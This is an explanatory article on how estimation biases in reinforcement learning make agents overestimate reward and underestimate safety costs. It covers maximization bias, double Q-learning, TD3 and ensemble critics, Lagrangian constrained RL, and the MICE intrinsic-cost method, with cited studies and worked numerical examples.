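# How exploration bonuses and regularizers bias an agent's learned judgments of risk

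## Value estimates, cost estimates and overconfidence about safety

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and faces a new situation. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train video-game players and robot controllers, and they also use it to tune language models.

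To choose between two actions, such an agent estimates how much reward each will bring and, if the task has dangers, how much harm. It learns these estimates from experience, and several ordinary parts of training bias them in predictable directions. One is taking the highest of several noisy estimates at face value. Another is the exploration bonus, an extra reward for states or actions the agent has seldom tried. Regularizers, which are terms added to the objective to keep the agent's behaviour random or otherwise in check, also bias the estimates. In a video game a biased estimate lowers the score, but where actions can do damage, it can lead the agent to treat a dangerous action as safe or to avoid a harmless one.

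### Values and how an agent learns them

The usual model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) give the standard definitions in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. A state describes the agent's situation fully enough that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The reward also depends on that state and action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

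The value, or Q-value, of an action is the average discounted sum of rewards that follows if the agent takes the action a in state s and then keeps to the policy π:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The symbol E stands for the average over chance in both the world and the policy. A value is always defined for a particular policy. For example, driving close to a ditch has a much lower value if a careless driver carries on from there than if a steady one does.

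Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum of the same kind, starting one step later. That gives the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next.

Suppose a delivery robot has two steps left in its task and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving down the corridor earns 2 points and brings it to a doorway, and going through the doorway earns 10 and ends the task. The doorway step has a value of 10, so the corridor step has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. During training, the true values are unavailable, so the robot uses a critic, a learned function (usually a neural network) that estimates them. If the critic currently estimates the doorway step at 14, the training target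 for the corridor step is 2 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6. Training an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the robot learn from each step without waiting for the end of the task, but it also passes errors back to earlier steps. Here, the overestimate of 4 points at the doorway raises the corridor target by 3.6 points.

If the robot then goes through the doorway a few times and collects 10, the doorway estimate falls and the corridor estimate follows. Chi and colleagues give a general guarantee that such errors shrink. They use the Bellman equation for the best possible policy, which replaces the policy's average next value with the highest one, and each exact application of it multiplies the largest error by at most γ. But the guarantee requires exact averages over next states. A neural network that learns from samples adds new error at each round,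 and if that error is mostly in one direction, bootstrapping can accumulate it faster than discounting reduces it.

### Putting a limit on harm

The simplest way to teach an agent about danger is to subtract points for it. How many points is a question with an exact answer in some cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step for ever, and derives how large C must be before every action that leads to the trap has a lower value than a safe action:

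$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

H is the number of steps within which a doomed agent is sure to reach the trap. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty just above 0.11 per step is enough if H is 10, but the penalty must exceed 1.73 if H is 100, because discounting gives later penalties less weight. The result holds for exact values, so a critic with errors can still rank a doomed action first.

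In most tasks nobody can compute such a figure, and some harm is tolerable anyway. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of safety tasks in which the agent sees only images, includes a baseline agent whose reward is reduced by a weighted cost. On one level, this agent had nearly zero cost and the highest reward of any method that stayed within the cost limit. But the balance between reward and cost varied widely across the four weights tested between 0.1 and 2, and the method offers no way to target a stated safety budget.

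A constrained Markov decision process keeps the two quantities apart. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for research on safe exploration, each environment has cost functions beside its reward function, and the agent must hold costs down while it maximizes reward. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as

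$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where J is the expected discounted reward of the policy, J_c its expected discounted cost, and d the limit. The limit applies to an average. A policy with a rare catastrophe can satisfy it, and for that reason some designers demand instead that no single step ever break a limit.

To stay within the cost limit d, the agent must estimate how much cost its policy causes, so it trains a second critic. This cost critic satisfies the same Bellman equation, with cost in place of reward. It is usually called a safety critic when the harm is a yes-or-no failure and it estimates the probability of that failure.

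What joins the two critics is a number called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximizes reward minus λ times cost, so λ works as a price on cost, and training adjusts the price as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right)$$

with η a small step size. When cost exceeds the limit the price rises, and when cost is under the limit the price falls.

An exercise in Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares two policies under a cost limit of 8. The first earns 90 at a cost of 12, and the second earns 70 at a cost of 5. Only the second is permissible, though an agent without a constraint would choose the first. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the first policy still scores higher, 66 to 60. With a penalty of 3, it scores lower, 54 to 55. The two tie at a penalty of 20/7, or about 2.86. If the penalty starts at zero and the step size η is 0.1,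 the agent begins with the first policy. That policy exceeds the limit by 4, so the penalty rises by 0.4 a round and passes the tie after eight rounds, when the agent switches to the second policy. The cost is then 3 under the limit, so the penalty falls by 0.3 a round, and the agent switches back two rounds later.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, liken the standard update to a controller that reacts only to accumulated error, and say this causes the oscillation and overshoot that make agents violate their constraints during training. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, still list the falling penalty among the likely causes of such violations: once the policy is safe, reward dominates again and may push the policy back into violating its constraints. This happens even when the cost estimates are perfect.

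### Which errors are errors about risk

Suppose the robot's doorway also carries a one-in-five chance of a collision, and a collision has a cost of 1. The true expected cost is 0.2 at the doorway and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 from the corridor. If the cost critic's estimate for the doorway is 0.05, bootstrapping gives an estimate of 0.045 for the corridor. With a limit of 0.1, the robot then treats the route as well within the limit, even though its true expected cost exceeds it.

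The reward estimate was also optimistic, at 14.6 when the true value was 11. It was too high, while the cost estimate was too low. Only the cost error is directly a wrong judgment of risk. The inflated reward estimate means that the robot will earn less reward than predicted, which need not hurt anyone.

| | Reward critic | Cost critic |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate above the true value | Optimistic: expects too much reward | Pessimistic: overcautious |
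| Estimate below the true value | Pessimistic: expects too little reward | Optimistic: overconfident about safety |

A reward critic's estimates reflect risk only to the extent that the designer has included harm in the reward. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery through the doorway, with a 0.2 chance of a collision that takes off 20. The doorway is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. A critic that estimates 10 may have left out the collision, or it may have included the collision correctly and overestimated the delivery by 4 points. Evidence that reward critics overestimate value is therefore evidence of overconfidence about safety only with a further argument that the error comes from underestimating harm.

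### A constant error can be harmless for reward and serious for cost

Only the order of the values matters when an agent chooses among actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) notes that if every value is too high by the same amount, the agent's preferences don't change and its policy should be no worse. Results from 1,000 randomly generated decision problems in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) support this fairly well. Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the highest next estimate, overestimated the optimal value by 33 on average, while double Q-learning, a variant designed to reduce overestimation, underestimated it by 16. The resulting policies fell short of the optimum by only 0.73 and 0.68, respectively.

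This reassurance is limited because, as van Hasselt and colleagues add, errors in practice differ from state to state, and bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

The agent must also compare its cost estimates with the limit, d. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that reward estimates far from the truth can still improve a policy if their order is right, whereas a slight error in the cost estimate can move the multiplier in the wrong direction. For a fixed estimate, the ideal multiplier is infinite if the estimate is above the limit and zero if it is below, so near the limit a tiny error can switch it from one to the other.

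A uniform error in the cost critic does harm by changing how costs compare with the limit. Suppose the critic underestimates the costs of Bista's two policies by 5, so that 12 and 5 appear as 7 and 0. Their order and the gap of 7 between them are still correct, so the agent makes the same choice as before at any given penalty weight. But 7 is under the limit of 8, so the penalty weight stays at zero and the agent keeps the policy whose true cost is 12. If the critic instead overestimates by 5, the costs appear as 17 and 10. Both are over the limit, so the penalty weight rises without end even though the agent is already using a permissible policy. With more policies to choose from, the agent would move to increasingly cautious ones. Bista lists an overestimating cost critic among the likely causes when a policy becomes uselessly conservative.

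An error in the reward critic does not have this effect, because the multiplier compensates for it. If reward estimates are all twice too large, the multiplier has to rise twice as high before the agent gives up the risky policy, but it will reach that level because it keeps rising while cost is over the limit. The multiplier cannot correct for a wrong cost estimate when it is updated from that estimate alone.

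Some algorithms update the multiplier with better information. Bista's sample code uses the observed cost, so a constant error in the critic cancels out. The methods that Wu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues aim to improve use the critic's own estimate. Liu and colleagues describe an overall offset as a shift of the effective threshold (in the example, a critic 5 too low turns a limit of 8 into a limit of 13). Their algorithm also uses the critic to look for safer actions near the one the policy proposes, and they correct the critic for this search. They subtract the average cost measured in the current round of training from the critic's average estimate, then remove the difference. They call this a heuristic, since the two averages come from different states and cover different stretches of time, and a single number cannot correct a critic that is too low in dangerous places and too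 high elsewhere.

### The true value, and three ways to miss it

To check whether an estimate is too low, researchers compare it with the true value, which is the average outcome of many runs of the same policy, with the same discounting. Wu and colleagues run the current policy for 100 episodes (complete attempts at the task) and average the discounted costs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, use 1,000 episodes. Both groups found cost critics that underestimated costs. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the same method for reward. It runs an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate, except for one random choice in a thousand, and subtracts the average return from the average prediction.

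Failure rates measured in test runs are noisy, especially for rare harms. If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs on average, a test of 100 runs will show no failures about nine times in ten, and a test of 1,000 runs will show none more than a third of the time. In those cases, a safety critic that predicts zero risk would pass the test.

An estimate can differ from the true value for three reasons. First, the estimator may be biased, meaning that it estimates the right quantity but is too high or too low on average. If we trained a hundred copies of the robot with fresh noise each time, their average cost estimate for the corridor would still be below 0.18.

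A critic's estimate can also exceed the actual reward because the designer has changed the objective. If the designer adds a novelty bonus worth 3 points to the corridor step, a critic that reports 14 may be exactly right about reward plus bonus. The estimate is too high only when read as a forecast of reward alone. Soft values can exceed reward for the same reason, because they count the policy's randomness as if it were reward. Running the policy again and including the bonus in the total tests for this. If the changed objective explains the gap, the gap closes. Van Hasselt and colleagues warn against confusing such deliberate bonuses for uncertain actions with overestimation, which arises after the agent has updated its estimates and they appear certain.

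The third possibility is unrepresentative data. The robot may have learned about the doorway at night, when nobody walks through it, or from the records of a more careful robot. Its estimate can be accurate for those conditions but far too low for its own behaviour at noon. Noon data from the robot itself would correct the estimate. More data would also reduce the noise that biases an estimator, but it would not fix a changed objective.

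In practice, these causes combine. Wu and colleagues attribute low cost estimates to the search for the policy with the lowest estimated cost, which favours estimates that err downwards. They say the problem is worse for methods that learn from the stored experience of earlier policies, because that experience no longer matches what the current policy does, and the mismatch enlarges the errors that the search favours.

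## Maximization bias: taking the highest of several noisy estimates

An agent that relies on the highest of a critic's estimates can overestimate value even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two routes are worth 10 points each, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11, independently of the other. The highest estimate is 9 only when both are 9, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 11, so it averages 10.5, which is 0.5 more than either route is worth. This upward error is called maximization bias.

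### Why the highest estimate is too high on average

Let X_i be the estimate for action i and μ_i its true value, with each estimate unbiased, so that E[X_i] = μ_i. The proof takes two lines:

$$\max_j X_j \ge X_i \;\text{ for every } i, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j X_j\big] \ge \mathbb{E}[X_i] = \mu_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

$$\text{and therefore}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\max_j X_j\big] \ge \max_i \mu_i$$

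The left side is strictly larger whenever there is some chance that another action's estimate exceeds that of the best action.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, but the size of the bias depends on how they are related. If the two route estimates always err together, both are 11 half the time and 9 the other half, so the highest averages 10 and there is no bias. The errors don't have to be random either. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that if all m actions in a state have the same true value and the errors in their estimates sum to zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)), where C is the mean squared error. With two actions and errors of +2 and −2, this minimum is 2 points.

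The bias usually grows with the number of options. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated its size in a 2006 paper on business decisions, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. For equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. So if ten routes are each worth 10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate averages about 13.1.

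Smith and Winkler considered managers who commission an analysis of several projects and approve the one with the highest estimated value. These managers should expect to be disappointed on average, even if their analysts are unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, credits them with the term and mentions a paper that the blogger co-wrote independently, which appeared a year later and proposed a similar statistical remedy.

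The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced a column of figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. Disappointment is the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the option chosen. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, where the original had 0.22. The original figure is close to the average gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the *best* option, but the manager in this example chooses a worse option 27 per cent of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, mistakes are rare and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07.

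Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisier estimates less weight, and then choose based on the combined estimates. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. Most of the corrections that reinforcement learning researchers have adopted don't use a prior.

### How bootstrapping passes the error back

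A manager suffers the curse once per decision. Q-learning suffers it at every update, because its training target for an action is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the effect for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. On average, m such errors divide the interval into m + 1 equal gaps. The highest error therefore lies one gap below the top, at ε − 2ε/(m+1), or ε(m−1)/(m+1). Discounting multiplies this by γ, so the target is too high by

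$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is the largest average error that this kind of noise can cause in one update. If one action is so much better than the rest that the error ranges do not overlap, the error averages zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected the error to be close to the maximum in robot navigation, because many small movements lead to almost equally good positions, and closer to zero in games, because few moves are good.

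With five equally good actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is too high by 0.6. If every state along a path offers such a choice, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of that error carries over to the state one step earlier. The update there adds a new error of 0.6, so that state's estimate is 1.14 too high. One step before that, the excess is 0.9 × 1.14 + 0.6, or about 1.63. Far enough back, the excess approaches 6, ten times the error of a single update. At γ = 0.99, it approaches 66.

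Maximization bias can reverse the order of the values. Thrun and Schwartz consider a task whose only reward is 1 point for reaching a goal, so true values should fall with distance from it. Each step back lowers the estimated value through discounting and raises it through maximization bias. With m actions and errors of up to ε, let c = ε(m−1)/(m+1). If γ is greater than 1/(1+c), the bias outweighs the discounting, and states further from the goal get higher estimates. For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, the threshold is γ = 0.9375. Their simulated robot, which earned 1 point at the goal and lost 1 in a collision, failed to learn at all with discount factors of 0.98 or more. One of the neural networks they tried often gave values 10 or more above their targets, although no attempt could earn more than 1.

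This failure also occurs without neural networks. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, had an agent learn roulette with a simple table of values. It could place any of 170 bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or leave the table, which paid $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates on every action, Q-learning valued each one-dollar bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The only noise came from the random payouts. A step size that gave more weight to recent results lowered these values only to about $9.60.

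### Selecting with one estimator and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt traced the problem to Q-learning's use of the same estimate twice, first to select an action and then to say how good it is. A lucky error that gets an action selected also inflates its value. Double Q-learning separates the two jobs by keeping two critics, A and B, which learn from different experiences. Each update has four steps:

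1. Pick at random which critic to update, say A.
2. Find the action in the next state that has the highest estimate according to A.
3. Look up B's estimate for that same action.
4. Move A's estimate towards the reward plus γ times B's figure.

Suppose critic A estimates the two routes, each worth 10, at 12 and 9. Q-learning would use the 12. Double Q-learning would instead use critic B's estimate of the first route. Nothing makes B overestimate that route just because A did, so B's estimate averages 10.

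When the routes differ in value, the result is too low. Suppose one route is worth 10 and the other 6, and noise leads critic A to select the worse one a fifth of the time. Critic B is right on average about whichever route A selects, so the estimate averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, below the best available value of 10. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate never exceeds the best true value on average, and that it falls short whenever there is some chance of selecting an inferior action. In roulette he found no significant underestimation, and the estimates converged much faster than those of Q-learning.

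Underestimation can also sustain itself. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* gives an example with two states and γ = 0.99. In the second state, every action earns 1 point per step forever, which is worth 100. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 1.1 points per step, which is worth 110 if it always stays. It can also earn 1 point and move permanently to the second state, which is worth 100 in total. Staying is better by 10 points, so errors of at most 1 point should not hide the difference.

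But the gap is that wide only if the critic already values the first state at 110. If it values the first state at 100.16, staying looks worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, against 100 for leaving. Errors of up to 1 point then make leaving look better 38 per cent of the time. The average of the two figures, weighted by how often noise selects each, is again 100.16, so the average update leaves the wrong value unchanged. Such a value is an approximate fixed point, and the three in this example are 100.16, 101.16 and the correct 110. The paper compares the two wrong ones to saddle points in optimization, where progress stalls but a disturbance can restart it, so they may slow an agent down without trapping it permanently.

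Double DQN (2015) applied the idea to neural networks. Its predecessor, DQN (deep Q-network), computes its targets with an older copy of its own network, which it updates at intervals to keep the targets steady. In Double DQN, the current network selects the next action and the older copy evaluates it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested, and that in two of the worst cases its scores fell as the overestimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of a human tester's.

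An old copy of a network is a poor second estimator, however, because it shares most of the current network's errors. Just after each refresh the two are identical, and the method reduces to ordinary Q-learning. When the two differ, Double DQN can underestimate values, as double Q-learning can, because the current network sometimes selects an inferior action and the older copy doesn't inflate that action's value.

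### Taking the minimum of several critics

A robot arm that can apply any amount of force has too many possible actions to compare one by one. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that the bias can still arise, even though these methods never compute a maximum. They compared two equally small changes to a policy, one that raises the critic's estimate as fast as possible and one that raises the true value as fast as possible. The first change leads to a higher estimate but a lower true value than the second. So unless the critic underestimates the second policy, it must overestimate the first, and training produces the first.

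They tested this on simulated walking and hopping robots, and the critic's estimates were clearly above the returns that the robots went on to earn. The Double DQN remedy hardly helped, because an actor changes slowly and the old and new networks were too alike. Two separately trained critics did better but still overestimated. Their own algorithm, TD3, uses the lower of two critics' estimates in the target for both:

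$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

If critic 1 estimates the next action at 14 and critic 2 at 11, the target uses 11.

Taking the minimum also introduces bias. For a fixed action and two unbiased critics with independent normal errors, the lower estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, just as the higher would be 0.56 too high. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low depends on how much the actor has already exploited the critics' errors. Fujimoto and colleagues accept the risk of underestimation because the actor tends to choose overestimated actions, which spreads their error, and to avoid underestimated ones. The minimum also falls further where the critics' errors vary more, so it steers the policy towards states with steadier estimates. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting policy updates safer, though their experiments measured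 reward and had no separate safety costs.

*Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) argues that TD3's two critics cause underestimation, and describes a variant that mixes the minimum of their estimates with the average. The original design is still in use, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, builds on it. Taking the minimum does not avoid the stalling problem either, since *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* found that it has multiple fixed points in a slightly altered version of the two-state example.

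Maxmin Q-learning adjusts the size of the correction through the number of critics, N. It takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, then picks the action with the highest of these minimums. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) extends Thrun and Schwartz's formula to this case. With one critic the bias is still γε(m−1)/(m+1), and as N grows it falls towards −γε. The table applies the extended formula to equally good actions and gives the bias as a multiple of ε, before discounting.

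| Number of critics | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 4 | −0.42 | 0.00 |
| 8 | −0.67 | −0.40 |

Four critics remove the bias almost exactly when there are ten actions but cause a large underestimate when there are two, so no single number of critics suits a task in which some states have many good actions and others have few. The table also holds ε fixed, but when the same data is split among critics, each is trained on less of it and makes larger errors.

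Other methods also try to avoid both overestimation and underestimation. In *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, Zhu and Rigotti (2021) constructed an estimate between those of Q-learning and double Q-learning. They proved that some setting of its one parameter removes the bias, but noted that in practice nobody can know which. G-learning softens the maximization while the estimates are still noisy.

### Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games

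Until 2025, deep versions of double Q-learning for tasks with a short list of actions used only part of the original method. *Deep Double Q-learning* added the rest. Its agent trains two value functions on separate batches of stored experience, and each function supplies the evaluations for the other's targets. The two functions are outputs of one network and share its inner layers.

*Deep Double Q-learning* compares this agent with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agents earned no reward. The new agent overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and learned better in 47. Its overall score, the average of the middle half of its results, measured relative to human play, was 31 per cent higher. The new agent also updated its network half as often, which could alone have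 slowed the build-up of error. But when the researchers doubled its update frequency in 11 of the games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

Making the two value functions more independent reduced the estimates further. With two separate networks, the agent frequently underestimated values, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23 per cent. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates again and substantially harmed play in the 11 games. The researchers conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance, because the changes that make the two value functions independent also make it harder for each to learn.

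### When the bias changes what the agent does

An error in the value estimates doesn't change the agent's choice if it is the same for every available action. The errors for the 170 roulette bets were almost identical, but leaving the table had no error because it always pays zero. Q-learning therefore preferred every losing bet to leaving.

The agent's estimates rarely have equal errors, because it has more data on some actions than others. The typical error of an average over n independent trials shrinks with the square root of n, so an action with 4 trials has five times the error of one with 100. Neural networks and other fitted functions add errors in the gaps between data points. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this by fitting curves to exact values at a few sampled states. The errors were larger where the samples were further apart, and a more flexible curve that passed through every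 sample had larger errors between them.

An attraction to noisy actions can help or harm an agent, depending on what those actions lead to. Lan and colleagues built a task in which one choice ends the attempt with no reward and the other leads to eight actions with very noisy rewards. When those rewards were slightly positive on average, Q-learning found the right policy fastest because its overestimates drew it towards the noisy actions, while double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. When the average was slightly negative, Q-learning's overestimates drew it to the wrong choice, and double Q-learning was fastest.

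When accidents are rare, an agent is especially likely to be misled about actions it has tried only a few times. Suppose the delivery robot knows that a corridor is worth 10 points and has made four trips through a new passage. A delivery by the passage earns 12 points, but one trip in five ends in a collision that takes off 20, so the passage is really worth 12 − 0.2 × 20 = 8. There is a 41 per cent chance that none of the four trips included a collision, in which case the average is 12 and the robot prefers the passage. A single collision would have brought the average down to 7 and kept the robot in the corridor. Four-trip averages are unbiased, but whenever the robot chooses the passage on this evidence, its estimate leaves out the collisions entirely. After 100 trips, the chance that the passage still looks better than the corridor is well under 1 per cent.

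More trips would correct the mistake, but one in five of them would end in a collision. Double Q-learning would give a less biased estimate of the chosen route's value, since a second critic with four trips of its own would estimate the passage at 8 on average. But the first critic could still select the passage after a lucky run. TD3's minimum would protect the robot even less, because both of its critics learn from the same experience, and if that contains no collisions, both estimates can leave out the danger. Thrun and Schwartz suggested changing the choice itself by training the estimator to predict low values wherever data are sparse. The robot would then stay in the corridor until it had better evidence about the passage, but it would also pass up new routes that are safe.

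## Cost critics: how the same error makes dangerous actions look safe

An agent that tries to limit harm favours actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to pick actions whose cost its critic has underestimated. This is maximization bias with the sign reversed, and it makes the agent overconfident about safety.

### Why the lowest cost estimate is too low on average

Let X_i be the estimated cost of action i and μ_i its true cost, with every estimate right on average. The proof of maximization bias still works with the inequalities turned round:

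$$\min_j X_j \le X_i \;\text{ for every } i, \quad\text{so}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_j X_j\big] \le \min_i \mu_i$$

Suppose five actions each have a true failure probability of 10 per cent, and the critic's estimates have independent, zero-mean, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages about 5.3 per cent, which looks acceptable if the limit is 6 per cent. Any one estimate has only a 16 per cent chance of falling below the limit, but there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five will.

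Gao and colleagues point out that when a cost critic is trained as in Q-learning, this error enters its targets because each target includes the lowest cost estimate for the next state. They also adapt Fujimoto and colleagues' argument to show that training an actor to lower the estimated cost can cause the same error without computing a minimum.

Because most constrained agents maximize reward minus λ times cost, errors in both estimates influence the choice. If n actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, with standard deviations σ_r for reward and σ_c for cost, the chosen action's cost estimate is too low on average by

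$$m_n\,\frac{\lambda\,\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\lambda^2\sigma_c^2}}$$

where m_n is the average highest of n standard normal errors (1.16 for five actions). If both standard deviations are 4, the underestimate is zero at λ = 0, 3.3 points at λ = 1 and 4.4 points at λ = 3, and it approaches 4.7 as λ grows. So when training raises the penalty because the policy has broken its limit, it also strengthens the agent's preference for actions with underestimated costs.

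### Passing a limit without being the lowest

An agent can also choose actions whose costs it has underestimated without looking for the lowest cost. Suppose a delivery robot may use any shortcut whose estimated failure probability is below 6 per cent, and it checks each one without comparing it to the others. Of 1,000 shortcuts, half have a true failure probability of 5 per cent and half 10 per cent, and the errors in the estimates again have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

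About 299 of the safer shortcuts pass, along with 79 of the dangerous ones. Half of all 1,000 estimates were too low, compared with 87 per cent of the 378 that passed. The average true risk of the permitted shortcuts is 6.0 per cent, right at the limit, although every one had an estimate below it.

The robot then uses the permitted shortcuts that earn the most reward. If the dangerous ones are faster, it will choose from those 79, whose estimates are all at least 4 points too low. Gao and colleagues describe the same pattern in constrained agents, which select high-reward actions that break the constraint because those actions look safe.

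One remedy is to require several critics to agree that an action is safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The shield uses the highest of four cost critics' estimates, so a single low estimate is less likely to get an action through. If the four critics' errors were independent, a dangerous shortcut would have only a 0.06 per cent chance of passing, but 87 per cent of the safer ones would fail too. Real critics make similar errors, so the shield would block fewer shortcuts of both kinds.

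### How far the measurements support this explanation

Gao and colleagues tested whether two established algorithms underestimate cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) makes small changes to the policy and checks the estimated cost of each. PID Lagrangian sets the Lagrange multiplier from the current excess cost, its trend, and its accumulated total. Across the simulated tasks, both algorithms' estimates were consistently and significantly below the costs measured over 1,000 episodes.

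Wu and colleagues found that SAC-Lagrangian severely underestimated costs. This algorithm adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, meaning that it reuses stored experience from earlier policies. In their two example tasks, the agent also did poorly at staying within its cost limit. When they deliberately raised the cost estimates, it complied better. This improvement is stronger evidence that low estimates cause violations than the correlation alone.

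These measurements don't establish that minimization caused the whole gap, because a critic can also underestimate costs it hasn't learned about yet. Gao and colleagues note in an appendix that a randomly initialized critic will probably start below the true cost in high-cost regions. CPO and PID Lagrangian train on fresh data from the current policy, which should correct much of the error that selection introduces, so slow learning plausibly explains part of their underestimation.

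Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found a similar bias in simulated navigation tasks where costs are rare. Critics underestimated costs early in training, when the agents also exceeded their cost limits. Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the rarity of cost signals, and conclude that in such tasks it is a bigger obstacle than the exploration method.

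Cost critics can also overestimate cost. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, trained a simulated hopping robot with the multiplier fixed at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and tried taking the minimum, average and maximum of two cost critics. The estimates were too high or too low depending on the multiplier, and no single rule suited every stage of training. Selection for low cost explains only the underestimates, so the overestimates must have another cause.

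Their own method trains 10 to 20 critics and averages most of their estimates, leaving out some of the highest or lowest. During training, it compares the estimates with measured costs and adjusts how many it leaves out to bring the average bias towards zero.

All these studies report bias averaged over states, which can obscure the most important errors. If a critic overestimates cost by 1 point in nine states out of ten and underestimates it by 9 points in the tenth, its average bias is zero. If the tenth state is the dangerous one, the agent will badly underestimate the risk there. The tasks are also simulations with artificial costs, such as a penalty for running above a set speed, and they provide little evidence about rare, severe accidents.

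### MICE: a penalty for resembling past accidents

Gao and colleagues designed MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation) to raise cost estimates where the agent has recently come to harm. The program stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost, compressed to speed up comparison. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and calculates an extra cost, called the intrinsic cost:

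$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}$$

Here l_i is the distance to the i-th stored state and ξ is 0.001. The intrinsic cost is 0.95 if all ten neighbours are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. The program then rescales the intrinsic cost to keep training stable.

MICE sets the critic's target to the ordinary cost, plus β times the intrinsic cost, plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This changes the objective to offset a biased estimator.

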